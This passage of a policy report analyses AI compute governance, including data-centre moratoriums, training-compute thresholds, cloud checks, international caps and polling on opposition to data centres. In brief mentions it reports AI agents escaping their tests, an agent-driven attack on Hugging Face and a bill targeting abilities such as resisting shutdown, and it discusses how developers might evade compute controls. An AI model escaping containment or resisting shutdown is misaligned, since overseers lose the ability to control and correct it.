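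The paper offers supporters of data-centre limits some encouragement, because it lists changing the overall pace of AI progress among the possible uses of compute controls. However, its authors disagree about which uses would be desirable. They also recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, which most capacity limits don't do. They warn that finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models run there. The owner would have to monitor customers' work and report it, which would take away some of their privacy.

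### Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a law places duties on a model's developer. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of a recent frontier training run. European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the procedure:

1. The developer adds up all the operations it uses to train the model.
2. When the total passes 10^25, or the developer learns that it will, the developer has at most two weeks to notify the Commission.
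3. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or is safe for some other reason.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
5. If the Commission rejects it, the developer must test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft.

The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold if the model is as capable as the most advanced ones. The EU kept the two-week deadline when it amended the AI Act in 2026, as the European Commission's *Article 52* shows.

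California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers count the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training to adapt the model), according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law applies once a developer has started training and intends to use that much compute. The developer doesn't have to tell the state about the run, but must publish a report when it releases the model. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Those with higher revenue must provide the safety frameworks and risk assessments described earlier.

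Neither law forbids a training run because of its size. The count only determines which developers have to do more.

### Reports from owners and checks by cloud companies

A government can also ask for reports about machines that could train a frontier model, even if no one has used them for that. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP and, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, on some large computing clusters. A cluster's owner measures its top speed and internal network speed, so officials can learn about the cluster before training starts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

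Cloud customer checks are based on the rule that banks must know who their customers are. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and can estimate whether the customer could reach a threshold. It would then have to verify the customer's identity and, depending on the rule, report the customer or refuse service. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, a few companies' records would cover much of frontier AI, but not developers that train on their own chips, as Google does. A customer could also divide its work between several cloud companies, so that each sees only part of it.

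California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defines a cluster as machines that share a network faster than 100 gigabits a second and are capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s, which would need about 140 MW before cooling. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires cloud companies to check their customers.

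### International caps

The most ambitious proposals would ban training runs above a certain size worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include numerical caps. The strictest would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used in a recent frontier run. The other three set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

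The strictest proposal would also monitor clusters of about 16 H100s or more. A cluster of 16 draws about 22 kilowatts, while New York's pause begins at 50 MW, more than 2,000 times as much. Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Enforcing a cap involves three tasks. Governments first have to make sure that known chips aren't breaking it. They would gather the chips in monitored buildings, where inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the company's account. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could switch them off.

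Next, governments would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building, which is feasible because there are few suppliers. Finally, they would search for hidden data centres using satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail first, as dangerous models need less compute. They consider only technical feasibility and do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

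No international agreement caps computing power and has inspectors check compliance. In October 2026 the EU was backing an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Such a body would do much less than a cap with inspectors, and the United States opposes international regulation of AI.

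### How the tools compare

| Test | Capacity limit | Training-compute threshold | Cloud customer checks | International cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of target | Most large computing sites in one area | Only models that took the most compute to train | Customers who rent enough chips for a large run | Large training runs everywhere |
| Telling dangerous uses from harmless ones | No | Not by itself, but safety tests can follow | Shows who the customer is and how much compute it rents | Inspectors can check the type of work, but size decides what is legal |
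| Ways to evade it | Build elsewhere or below the size limit | Train a smaller model or adapt someone else's | Own the chips or divide the work | Hide a site or find methods that need less compute |
| Cost to others | Less capacity for every kind of user | Small, since few companies have duties | Some loss of privacy | Loss of useful larger models, and inspectors with access to trade secrets |
| Legal power today | Many states and local governments | EU and California, and New York from January 2027 | Not in SB 53 or the AI Act | None |

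Limits on data-centre capacity are less precise than compute thresholds. New York's pause exempts data centres used mainly for medical care, but a hospital that stores its records with a commercial cloud company gets no benefit, because most of that company's customers aren't hospitals. The pause applies to a new data centre for that company's customers just as it does to one for frontier training. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP wouldn't affect the hospital.

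The legal power to impose capacity limits is better established than the power to impose controls based on computing power, since hundreds of communities have already used it. Officials can also check the size of a building themselves, whereas the EU and California depend largely on developers to count their own FLOP. Capacity limits can also reduce the total amount of computing power. A law like SB 53 does not, so it is too weak for anyone whose main aim is to slow AI down.

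### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence is that smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which has more than 20 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On one public leaderboard, the best small models' average score rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

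She also finds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP rather than another number. Under a compute threshold, two models trained with the same number of FLOP are classed as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. Poor definitions also create loopholes. Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data, so a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping that data below half of the total.

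Later estimates support Hooker's point about smaller models. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated in 2025, the compute needed for a given ability falls like this:

FLOP needed after t years = FLOP needed today ÷ 3.5^t

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^25 after one year and 8 × 10^24 after two, which is below the EU's threshold. With a 2-fold improvement each year, the low end of the estimated range, the requirement would take a little over three years to fall below that threshold. Small developers may benefit less than these figures suggest, because the biggest past gains favoured large training runs. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

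Meanwhile, the thresholds cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 of those will exceed 10^26. Regulators therefore have reason to lower the threshold to keep covering dangerous models, but also to raise it to keep their workload manageable. Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically to cover the top few per cent of each year's models, alongside an index combining several measures of risk. A moving threshold would slow the growth in regulators' workload, but it could exempt a model as dangerous as last year's best simply because many newer models had overtaken it.

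The EU and California have each partly addressed the problem of rules becoming outdated. The European Commission must adjust its threshold when technology changes. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Inference, fine-tuning and the case for a first filter

Training FLOP also doesn't measure what happens after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold could become as powerful as one above it if it were run with enough inference compute. The gains level off, though, and a model as capable as GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much inference compute. Regulators could count inference as well, but the total would then depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer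 can't know in advance.

This problem has become more important as inference has grown. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, involved hundreds of agents running at once. Capacity limits have an advantage here, because a cap on megawatts restricts inference as well as training, though it restricts harmless inference just as much.

Compute-based controls can also miss fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In the EU, someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A person could therefore remove the safeguards from an open-weight model while staying far below that threshold.

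Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) see them as one tool among many and want capability tests to supplement them. The threshold is a first filter that picks out models for a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy for risk to determine whether a dangerous activity may go ahead.

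*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies to Hooker by distinguishing rules about process from rules that restrict what developers may do. A company loses very little if it has to register a harmless model, but it and its customers could lose a lot if the government bans the model, so a ban needs much better evidence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) adds that a compute threshold lets governments intervene early. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, but must train a model before testing it.

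*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This is consistent with using the threshold as a first filter. It helps decide which companies have to answer, and officials can then look into what the models did.

Hooker's critique is therefore much stronger against a ban based on FLOP than against a duty to register or test a model, which makes it a serious problem for the proposed international caps. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) concede that restricting large training runs is "an imprecise approach" that may make AI only marginally safer.

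The critique applies even more strongly to capacity limits as AI safety regulation. Megawatts are a worse guide to danger than FLOP because they don't even indicate whether a site trains AI. Refusing a permit also doesn't trigger a safety test.

### Would size limits scatter frontier training?

Masley thinks it is lucky for AI governance that frontier models need a small number of huge campuses, which give off a lot of heat and are fairly easy to find. Pressure to split the computing among smaller buildings would make it harder to know where frontier training happens.

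Smaller data centres are harder to detect by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. A 10 MW site needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

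A developer that built just below the usual American size limits of 20 to 50 MW would still have sites large enough for satellites to find. OpenAI's 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 would fill 39 sites of 49 MW each. Inspectors would have to pick these out from the many other data centres of that size, then visit 39 places instead of a handful. To keep each site below 10 MW, OpenAI would need at least 190 sites, each with its own power supply and staff.

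Developers also have a good reason to keep training at one site, because distance slows the connections between chips. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warns that new methods for training across many sites could complicate compute thresholds, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect training over slower connections to make enforcement harder. But the largest AI sites keep getting bigger, so spreading training across sites doesn't seem to be the main trend yet.

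Local limits haven't pushed developers far towards splitting up their projects. A developer that can move a whole project elsewhere, as xAI did from Memphis, has little reason to split it. Some rules also prevent developers from splitting a project locally, as Mandan's proposed limit on combined demand would.

Developers couldn't avoid a national size limit by moving to another state. If the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill became law, it would apply to new AI data centres above 20 MW, and building many sites just below that size would be one of the few ways left to expand in the United States. The limits most likely to slow AI would therefore also give developers the strongest reason to spread their chips across many small sites.

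Splitting a training run across sites would affect oversight differently under different rules. The EU and California count a model's total training FLOP wherever the chips are, so dividing a run between 50 sites wouldn't exempt a developer, although it could make a false count harder to detect. Rules that cover only single data centres or fast internal networks, such as the cluster rules in Biden's order and SB 1047, could miss scattered sites altogether. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by counting thousands of high-end chips as one large cluster even if they are "distributed over many locations".

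Records of who bought the chips would also remain useful. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had found the buildings for only 15% of them. Epoch AI has located many more since. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might still have no known owner, enough for a very large hidden cluster if one organisation had them all.

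Seven of the eight international proposals include a register of chip locations, which would make scattering much less of a problem. A national government could set one up by requiring reports from chip sellers and owners. A county can refuse to host the chips but has no power to find out where they go instead.

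## Does the campaign against data centres help or hinder direct rules on AI?

A moratorium that removes little computing power could still affect whether legislators write direct rules on AI, by giving them a reason to do so or an excuse not to. Much depends on why people oppose data centres, since politicians will try to give those people what they want.

### Why people oppose data centres

Gallup first polled Americans on data centres in March 2026. It asked whether they favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). 48% were strongly opposed, 23% were somewhat opposed and 27% were in favour. By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. The sample was 1,000 randomly selected adults, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Americans do not want AI data centers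 in their backyards* (2026).

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly. In the first survey by the research service Heatmap Pro, 43% supported a nearby data centre and 42% opposed one, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. By August 2026, 75% were opposed. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that the August survey reached 2,045 registered voters, mainly by text message.

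When pollsters ask opponents of data centres for their reasons, most cite the effects of the buildings themselves. In April, Gallup asked 2,054 members of its panel an open question. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. Pollution came up in 16% of answers. About a fifth of opponents mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher bills. Concerns about AI accounted for most of the remaining answers. Masley reports a similar pattern in Heatmap's open-ended answers, where very few people gave a reason related to AI safety.

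Brookings, by contrast, has called data centres a proxy for citizens' feedback on AI itself, and some evidence supports this. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 3,200 adults how far five factors, including "AI development", had influenced their view of a local data centre. Nearly 80% of opponents said they had considered all five. But people readily agree that a factor mattered once a pollster has named it. When opponents in the same survey answered in their own words, the most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment".

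People may also choose arguments to suit their audience. A planning board can refuse a building because of its noise or water use, but seldom because AI might take people's jobs, so someone who fears AI has good reason to talk about water at a hearing. This could explain what people say in public meetings, but it is a poor explanation of their answers to anonymous surveys.

Opposition to local data centres does not seem to come mainly from fear of AI. The best evidence is a pair of surveys reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition rose from 49% to 61%, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country showed no statistically significant change (42% in spring and 39% in summer). Heavy AI users were much less likely than non-users to expect harm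 (29% compared with 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% compared with 64%).

These results suggest Masley is right about what caused the recent rise in opposition, but they don't show that opponents are happy with AI. In the summer survey of 1,320 adult citizens, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 61% opposed local data centres, so at least 29% held both views.

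Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, looked for motives in 798 Reddit posts and their 102,328 comments. They used a language model to label each post as for, against or neutral, then grouped its explanations for the posts it had labelled "against":

| Main theme | Share of opposing posts |
|---|---|
| Use of scarce resources | 43% |
| Disputed approvals and secrecy | 34% |
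| Political opposition, including calls for a pause | 13% |
| Who benefits and who pays | 8% |

None of the four themes was the danger of AI itself. However, the model's labelling rules counted worries about water, electricity, cost or health as opposition but had no such rule for worries about AI, so the method could have missed some people who oppose data centres because of AI. The posts also end in January 2026, before most of the local bans. Even so, the phrase that attracted the most votes and comments among opposing posts was "Bernie Sanders", so a politician who links data centres to AI was already drawing attention to both.

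Much of the opposition also seems conditional. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), an advocacy group's survey of 5,428 people, found that voters favoured data centres powered by clean energy by 25 percentage points. In the University of Virginia's survey, the median person who did not support a local data centre would have changed their mind for a one-time tax rebate of $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million, less than 1% of the $38 billion that Epoch AI gives as the price of a gigawatt of computer power. People may ask for more when the offer is real, but a company could meet demands like these without changing its AI.

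### What the federal moratorium would do

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is an attempt to turn opposition to data centres into rules on AI. The opening findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, are almost all about AI. They quote technology executives and scientists on job losses, surveillance and human extinction, and only one describes a data centre.

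The bill covers any site that meets either of two tests:

1. The site develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its power supply.
2. It can draw more than 20 MW, and it either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or uses liquid to cool its hardware.

The second test exempts large data centres with only ordinary, air-cooled cabinets drawing about 10 kilowatts each. A bank could keep expanding that kind of site, which makes the bill more precise than New York's order. The first test would make it risky for an AI developer to build many sites just below 20 MW, because officials could still decide that they ran AI at scale. The bill doesn't define "at scale", so companies would probably fight over the term in court.

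At sites that meet either test, the moratorium would stop new construction, projects already under way, and upgrades to existing facilities. If courts decided that "upgrading" included new chips, owners would lose their main way of adding computing power during a freeze. If compute would otherwise triple each year, as assumed earlier, a one-year freeze would then put developers a full year behind instead of about eight months.

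To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to check that they are safe and effective and don't threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Government policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth of AI companies.
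- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

The new legislation would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

Companies can keep building data centres if Congress does nothing. The bill would stop them from building until Congress acted, which would give them a reason to lobby for safeguards instead of against them. The pressure would be considerable, since a year's delay would cost them about $54 billion for every 10 GW, based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of $543 million for a 100 MW site.

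But companies could also lobby for repeal, which would cost them less than accepting the safeguards. One Congress can't stop the next from repealing its laws, so the conditions would hold only while a majority wanted them. The bill's list of conditions is also very long. A developer might agree to federal testing, but that alone wouldn't lift the moratorium, because Congress would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Such broad conditions make it harder to use the bill to bargain over AI safety alone.

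An export clause meant to limit relocation would ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. Probably no country has all of these laws, so the ban would cover allies such as Canada and Finland as well as China. But manufacturers in Taiwan make most advanced chips, so the clause would work only if American export law also covered chips shipped directly from Taiwan to other countries.

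The bill would require little information about AI. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and several other subjects, but the reports would not have to include which models the site trains or runs.

### The bill's prospects

In March 2026, most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea of a moratorium, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed 15 sponsors by the end of August, all Democrats. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Foreign Affairs Committee.

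Some senior Democrats have since backed a national moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, called for one the week the House bill appeared. Jim McGovern, an original cosponsor of the bill, is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely decides how bills reach the House floor. He and others urged Congress to pass the bill at a press conference on 17 November, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Two newly elected members also called for a moratorium.

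Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so Pallone and McGovern could chair their committees from January. The current bills expire when this Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump could then veto a moratorium, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. He has accused communities that block data centres of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

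A few Republicans might vote for a moratorium. In the week after the election, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged fellow Republicans to pass one before they lost their majority, as Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas has said he would support local moratoriums, a much smaller commitment. The economist Matt Hasan, quoted by Newsweek, warns that a coalition wanting companies to answer for their costs is not the same as one ready to halt construction nationally.

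Other campaigners want to go further than a temporary halt. In November, CASSE, a group that argues for an economy without continual growth, proposed a Limits to AI Act. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) presents it as a way to limit AI's threats to people and nature. The article begins with AI agents that escaped their tests, then turns to energy, noting that the largest data centre of 2010 could draw 0.1 GW while some now draw up to 2 GW. The proposal links fear of AI to opposition to data centres more closely than most local campaigns do, but CASSE is small and few legislators share its wider goal.

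### How the campaign could help

Opposition to data centres brings together people who rarely agree. Grist, an environmental news site, reports survey data in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data centre, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. Evan Sutton, a communications consultant who has connected opponents from different places, sees a rare chance to build alliances across party lines. A push for direct rules on AI could benefit from such alliances. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That partisan gap was 22 percentage points, compared with 15 on local data centres.

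The campaign also gives politicians an audience for talking about AI. At the November press conference, McGovern said the White House was "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". Food & Water Watch, which hosted the event, connects what data centres do to communities with what "unregulated AI is doing to society" in *The People Have Spoken*. Even Masley thinks the backlash could be a good opportunity to invite more people to think seriously about AI.

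There is little sign so far that the campaign against data centres has changed public demand for AI regulation. In the Annenberg surveys, that demand stayed the same during the four months in which opposition to data centres rose by 12 points. Demand was already high, though, and the campaign could still matter if it persuaded legislators to act on a view most voters already held.

It is harder to judge whether opponents have any bargaining power. Masley's impression is that AI companies mostly go elsewhere rather than fight local opposition, and spend little of their revenue on countering it, which suggests they aren't very worried. Gizmodo, however, describes the industry as alarmed. Supporters of the campaign could answer that moving gets harder as more places refuse, and that a national moratorium would leave companies nowhere in the country to build.

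The power to refuse a data centre and the power to regulate AI also often belong to different levels of government. A county council can grant a permit in exchange for quieter fans or a payment to the schools. It can't offer to lift its ban in return for a federal testing law, because the company can't pass one and the county has no authority over Congress. State governments are better placed to make such a trade, since they issue permits and can also pass AI laws. For example, a governor could offer to end a pause on permits if AI companies stopped opposing a bill on independent audits.

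### How it could hinder

Masley fears that voters will give politicians credit for a symbolic act. He thinks voters now see a candidate who wants to ban data centres as tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules on AI companies to prevent catastrophes. Once a politician has backed a moratorium, voters may feel that someone has dealt with AI, and the next legislator to propose rules on frontier models has to explain why a second AI bill is necessary.

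If this were already happening on a large scale, people should have become less eager for regulation as local bans spread. The Annenberg figures show no such change up to mid-July. But the survey ended only five days after New York's governor signed the first statewide pause, when most of the places that voted on limits in 2026 had not yet voted. It also measured what people wanted, while Masley worries about which politicians they reward.

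The campaign also risks making AI safety partisan. Opponents of regulation could dismiss a bill on model testing as more environmental politics from the left, especially if its best-known supporters also wanted to ban data centres. In polling by Public First (2026), Democratic voters increasingly see the cause as belonging to their own party.

Campaigners have already seen opposition to fracking, a way of extracting gas by pumping liquid into rock, become partisan. New York banned fracking in 2014. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch told Grist that many Republicans objected to fracking at first, and he expected other states to follow New York. Instead, fossil-fuel lobbyists and Republican officials presented the campaign as an attack on energy production and working-class jobs. Only five states now have a ban. In the 2024 presidential race, Trump often attacked Kamala Harris for her 2019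 promise to ban fracking.

Data centres haven't followed the same course yet. Texas's Republican governor ordered an audit, and Hawley wants a national moratorium. Even if data centres become a partisan issue, Republicans could still reject limits on them and support rules on AI models. A bill like S. 4214 poses a greater risk because it ties federal approval of AI products to union labour and climate rules, so a Republican who wanted only the approval requirement would have to vote for the labour and climate rules too.

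Masley's last objection is that AI safety groups could lose people's trust. Many people have come to oppose data centres because of claims he considers wrong or misleading. One influential headline implied that a data centre's everyday water use had dried up its neighbours' taps, when the story was about the centre's construction. If AI safety groups repeated such claims, people who later learned the facts could reasonably doubt the groups' warnings about more capable AI too.

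He also thinks exaggerated environmental claims encourage the view that AI is useless as well as wasteful. People who believe this may avoid chatbots and never see how fast they improve. But people who don't use AI can still worry about it. In the Annenberg survey, those who had not used it in the past month were the most likely to expect it to harm the country, though they may be worrying about job losses or misinformation rather than the dangers of very capable systems.

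Data centres do cause some local harms, so campaigners don't need to rely on weak claims. Companies are partly to blame for the confusion because they keep their water and energy use secret. That doesn't excuse false claims, but better disclosure would reduce the confusion without ending the campaign.

An article in Jacobin makes a different objection, from the left. It calls moratoriums a "massive strategic blunder" and argues that they would probably make wealth more concentrated, although one of their supporters' aims is to reduce that concentration. The earlier evidence about who owns computing power suggests this is a real risk. If AI companies grew richer because a moratorium kept out competitors, they would also have more money to lobby against direct rules.

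### What opponents have won

Opponents have so far won concessions mostly on electricity. Companies have pledged to protect other customers from higher bills, but these pledges are voluntary. Sanders said in March that voters needed more than "voluntary assurances", according to Fortune.

The House later passed a bill on electricity costs by a large majority. According to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026), it would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay for the electricity they use. Regulators could still reject the idea. In the Senate, opponents blocked Ohio Republican Jon Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have made technology companies pay for the power plants and grid equipment their data centres need. Trump said he would have signed it.

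Trump is willing to sign that bill but attacks local bans, which suggests that the industry's allies find it easiest to make concessions on electricity costs. If Congress passes a similar law in 2027, people who joined the campaign because of their electricity bills may leave before anyone has won a rule on AI.

The conditions that politicians attach to a pause show what they expect to get for lifting it:

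| Measure or proposal | What would end the pause or let a project proceed | Any condition on AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's pause | A completed study of effects on the grid, water, air and communities | No |
| Texas audit | A review of the site's incentives, water, ownership and use of the grid | No |
| Pause promised by Texas governor-elect Hinojosa | State laws to protect residents, with skilled union labour and no non-disclosure agreements | No |
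| Georgia moratorium proposed by Senator Raphael Warnock | Projects that don't raise bills or pollute, and involve no secret or overly generous deals | No |
| S. 4214 | Laws on AI approval, jobs and data centres | Yes |

Newsweek reports that Warnock announced his position after visiting the proposed site of an OpenAI data centre. But none of his conditions would affect what OpenAI does with its models.

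None of these concessions restricts an AI system or requires anyone to test one. This counts against the idea that local opposition will naturally lead to AI rules. Politicians have responded to the complaints they hear most often, which are about bills, water and secrecy. Data-centre limits might still produce AI rules, since hardly anyone who controls a permit has asked for them.

### Model regulation in elections and legislatures

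Data centres were a major issue in the 2026 midterm elections, but candidates seem to have paid much less attention to rules for the most capable models. Six weeks before the vote, Sanders was still urging candidates to take up a proposed ban on superintelligence (AI more capable than people), saying they "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

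Sanders had introduced that bill on 3 September, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas as a sponsor, MeriTalk reports. A summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out its main provisions:

- Nobody may develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".
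- Developers must pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models.
- The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command.
- Individuals who break the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

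The definition is very broad. Some models already match or beat people on many tasks, so a court might have to decide whether the ban covered them. But the bill regulates AI directly, and its pause would apply to work on existing chips as well as new ones. It would also avoid one weakness of S. 4214, because the agency could end the pause without waiting for Congress to settle questions about jobs, climate and union labour.

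Sanders therefore went from proposing a moratorium on data centres to proposing a ban on one kind of AI in less than six months. This is good evidence against the claim that a politician who backs a moratorium will stop there. It is weaker evidence that the data-centre campaign led to the second bill, because the attack on Hugging Face happened in between. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places the bill amid calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced AI. Hawley's concern about AI came before his support for a data-centre moratorium, since he investigated OpenAI after the attack and called for the moratorium only after Republicans lost the election.

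AI companies also began asking for rules after AI agents broke out of their tests in the summer. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed legislation to slow AI development, though safety experts warn that it would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar and Sanders responded by promoting their own ban. This debate is about what developers may do with their models, and the escapes seem to have done more to start it than any refusal of a data-centre permit.

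State legislatures are a better test of whether limits on data centres crowd out direct rules, and neither California nor New York seems to have treated one as a replacement for the other. Both states passed their frontier-model laws in 2025, before most of the local bans. In 2026, as the bans spread, California's legislature still passed bills on chatbots and automated dismissals, and New York set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act four months after pausing data-centre permits.

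Both states were already interested in regulating AI, however, so they may not be typical. Masley's worry applies more to places where data centres are the first AI issue voters and politicians have dealt with. In Texas, for example, neither candidate for governor included rules on AI models in their plans for data centres.

Campaigners could add an AI condition, such as a ban on selling models that nobody outside the company has tested, to a local data-centre measure. A court might well strike the condition down, because few counties have the power to regulate software, but the vote would still show how many people who oppose data centres also want rules on the AI systems inside them. None of the 41 data-centre contests on 3 November included a question about such rules.
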